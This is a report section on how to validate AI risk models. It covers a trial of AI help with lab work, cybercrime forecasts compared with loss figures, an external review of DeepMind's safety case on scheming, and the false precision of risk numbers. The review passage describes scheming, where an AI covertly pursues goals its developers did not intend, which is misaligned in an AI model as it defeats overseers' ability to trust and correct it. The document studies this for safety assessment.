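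Researchers can also test part of a pathway by experiment. Models of biological attacks depend on an estimate of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to measure this in 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that represented the core of a longer laboratory process.

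The results, published in 2026, surprised people who had expected AI to help a lot. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more completion in the AI group, or one fewer in the internet group, would have made the rates almost equal.

The trial had so few successes that its rough 95% interval runs from AI lowering the completion rate by 10 percentage points to AI raising it by 7. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 5% to 10%.

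Even so, the trial can test one assumption in Righetti's calculation, that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus. An increase of 10 percentage points is outside the trial's interval, so the AI models of mid-2025 probably didn't help that much, at least for people like these participants. Righetti didn't claim that they did. The trial doesn't test what would follow if AI gave that much help.

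Testing a causal link directly also helps. Laboratory procedures take manual skill and practice, which written tests don't measure. Without a direct test, an analyst could easily have assumed that beginners would do well in the laboratory with help from AI models, because the models already did well on written biology tests in 2025.

However, AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The participants were beginners, and AI might help trained biologists more or less. This kind of trial also can't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

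Jackson and colleagues call this kind of check partial validation and consider it underexplored. They suggest that analysts compare a trial's results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model, because once analysts have adjusted an estimate to fit a trial, the trial can no longer test it. Murray and colleagues want to go further and publish their predictions before a trial starts, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

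Some links will remain impossible to test in trials. Murray and colleagues point out in their cyber paper that nobody can run a realistic trial in which the most capable state hackers attack espionage targets with and without AI. A trial also measures only the AI models that exist at the time, while governments want to know about future ones.

### Has cybercrime risen as predicted?

Cyberattacks happen every day, so they should offer the best chance to compare a model's total with reality. SaferAI's models predicted more damage in most scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, and generally much more once AI could solve every task in the two benchmarks. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and consistent annual figures show no change, Murray and colleagues would treat that as significant evidence against the model.

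An analyst making the comparison first has to know how capable the attackers' AI is. SaferAI set the 2025 frontier at 55% on Cybench, the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at 12.5% on BountyBench, the score of a coding tool using OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had released o3 in April, so the second figure was somewhat out of date by October.

SaferAI chose its benchmarks partly because no AI system had come close to the maximum score. In February 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of the Cybench tasks it was tested on, given 30 attempts at each. SaferAI's standard is harder, because it requires a system to solve a task more than nine times out of ten. But the result suggests that Cybench will soon be unable to distinguish between leading models, if it still can. Once a system comes close to the maximum score, the risk estimate stops rising, even if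 later models are far more dangerous.

Measuring the losses is no easier. The forecast covered roughly the following 12 months, and full-year figures for 2026 won't exist until 2027. Earlier data are noisy. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024, a third more than for 2023. Ransomware payments fell by about a third over the same period, to around $814 million, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Depending on which figure they cited, an analyst could argue that AI was or wasn't making crime worse.

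The predicted rise could also be real but too small to see in the total. Suppose AI doubles the damage an attacker does, but only a quarter of attackers have full access to it. Total damage then rises by 25%, which is less than the usual year-to-year change in either of those series.

Several other changes complicate the comparison:

- Attackers change their methods. One SaferAI model predicts many more "double extortion" attacks per group, in which criminals both encrypt and steal a company's data, once AI can solve all of BountyBench. But Clop, a group known for such attacks, now increasingly just steals the data. A count of double extortion could fall while crime rises.
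- Defenders improve too, sometimes with AI, and the models leave this out.
- Sources disagree about how much damage the same attacks caused.
- Records of attacks rarely say whether the criminals used AI.
- As more attackers use AI, there are fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

So no one can yet confirm or rule out the predicted rise. Murray and colleagues think trials with predictions published in advance may give the clearest evidence, but that companies which see huge numbers of attacks, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, may also be able to detect large changes. These companies could notice a change in how often attackers succeed at a particular step, which would test a risk model far better than the total loss would. Murray and colleagues advise anyone who tries this to record the abilities of both the best closed AI models and the best downloadable ones, since criminals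 may use them differently.

### Finding missing pathways

The best way to check whether a model leaves out a pathway altogether is to have other people trace their own pathways and compare them, since better data wouldn't reveal the gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives a detailed example. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

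The safety case was about scheming, which means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm in this way. The argument has a simple form:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI system needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
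3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first premise is that severe harm occurs only when certain conditions are all present. A fault tree represents this as an AND gate with no other path to the harm. A single case of severe harm without one of these conditions would refute the premise, but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

DeepMind had argued that stealth is necessary for severe harm because employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers looked for counter-examples and found two accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market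 in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents happened because somebody had privileged access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed, and neither involved stealth.

CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, and the reviewers defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind could also reply that it meant only deliberate harm, and nobody intended either accident. But the safety case would then cover less than its broad wording suggests, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant it to include harm from mistakes. They think ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

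The reviewers also traced their own pathways before judging DeepMind's. Some lead directly to harm. Others first weaken a company's defences, for instance because its staff come to rely too much on AI, which leaves the company less able to resist a later model. An analysis that considers one model at a time could easily miss this second kind. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples to support the claim about employees, only a short comparison with how companies oversee their staff.

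Their review is limited too, because they had little contact with DeepMind and no access to internal documents. The company may have had answers that it didn't publish. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on the model's release or wrote it purely as research. Some of them are from SaferAI, which promotes risk modelling. But the counter-examples are public events, and readers can judge the logic for themselves.

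An independent analysis can also give a rough estimate of how many pathways are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team lists 20 pathways, a second team lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every pathway was equally easy to find, there would be about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 pathways. The teams have found 25, so about five are missing. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious pathways and overlook the same strange ones, so the true number is probably higher.

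Near misses can also reveal missing pathways, as they did for nuclear power. Jackson and colleagues complain that AI has few documented near misses. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an exception, because an outside organisation investigated it and published its findings.

### Keeping a model up to date

A model can pass all these checks and then become wrong as the world changes. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a register of every assumption in a risk model, with its evidence and the analysts' confidence in it. For the power grid model, analysts might record a 0.4 chance that recovery fails, cite two emergency drills as the evidence, and mark their confidence as low. If the operator later dismisses a third of its engineers, somebody can find the affected estimate and change it.

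The workshop's participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought analysts should update it in response to events and not only on a schedule. These events include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, new test results, and the discovery that an important assumption is false. To notice them, analysts would need incident reports, information about threats, and records of how people use AI models. Companies hold much of this information, so outsiders can update a risk model properly only if the companies share it.

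The DeepMind safety case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, but the company is working to improve some of those abilities because they make an AI product more useful. The external reviewers therefore wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for AI more broadly. In older industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's design until its retirement, while AI researchers mostly write about showing that a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions throughout their design and not just because they pass a test at the end. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms what a company has already decided. A risk model could fail in the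 same way if a company calculates it once, just before a release, and never looks for evidence against it.

To decide which assumptions deserve the most attention, analysts can use sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In the grid model, attackers get in with probability 0.7 and recovery fails with probability 0.4, so the probability of both is 0.28. If the chance of getting in could be from 0.65 to 0.75, the result varies only between 0.26 and 0.3. If the chance of failed recovery could be from 0.2 to 0.6, the result varies between 0.14 and 0.42. Running more drills would therefore be more useful than doing further research on attackers.

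Jackson and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis to measure a model's quality when there are no outcomes to compare it with. They also suggest checking whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still be wrong, because changing the numbers in a fault tree doesn't add a branch that the analyst left out.

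### Do precise figures mislead?

Critics of quantitative risk models object that numbers make guesses look like measurements. The grid model's total of 0.28 looks accurate to the nearest percentage point even if both inputs could be off by half. Workshop participants worried that detailed models in particular would create a false sense of accuracy. SaferAI does little to ease this worry when it instructs the language model simulating its experts not to use only round numbers and to avoid words such as "roughly", on the grounds that vagueness could make its estimates worse.

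The main report of the Reactor Safety Study discussed uncertainty at length, but people remembered its comparison with meteorites. A politician who hears that an AI model has a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe may likewise not ask where the number came from.

Murray and colleagues reply that published figures let experts see exactly where they disagree. If one expert says AI will make ransomware "significantly" worse and another says "moderately", they may mean the same thing or differ by a factor of ten. If they give figures for each step, they may find that they disagree only about how many new criminals AI will attract, and they can then look for evidence on that. Figures are also easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly", which fits almost any outcome.

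This is a good argument for giving figures to other analysts, who can see the reasoning and challenge it, but a less convincing one for putting a single total in a press release. Murray and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Wide ranges help, but only if they reflect the actual uncertainty. The Lewis group's main complaint about the Reactor Safety Study was that its ranges were too narrow. Refusing to give a probability also has drawbacks. A company that does so still has to decide whether to release its AI model, and releasing it implies that the company considers the risk low enough. Without a figure, nobody can check that judgement or notice when it changes.

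How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its purpose. If a model's estimates could be all ten times too high or all ten times too low, a government could still use the model to choose between two safeguards, but not to certify that a risk is just below a limit. Anyone validating a model therefore needs to know first which decision it is for.
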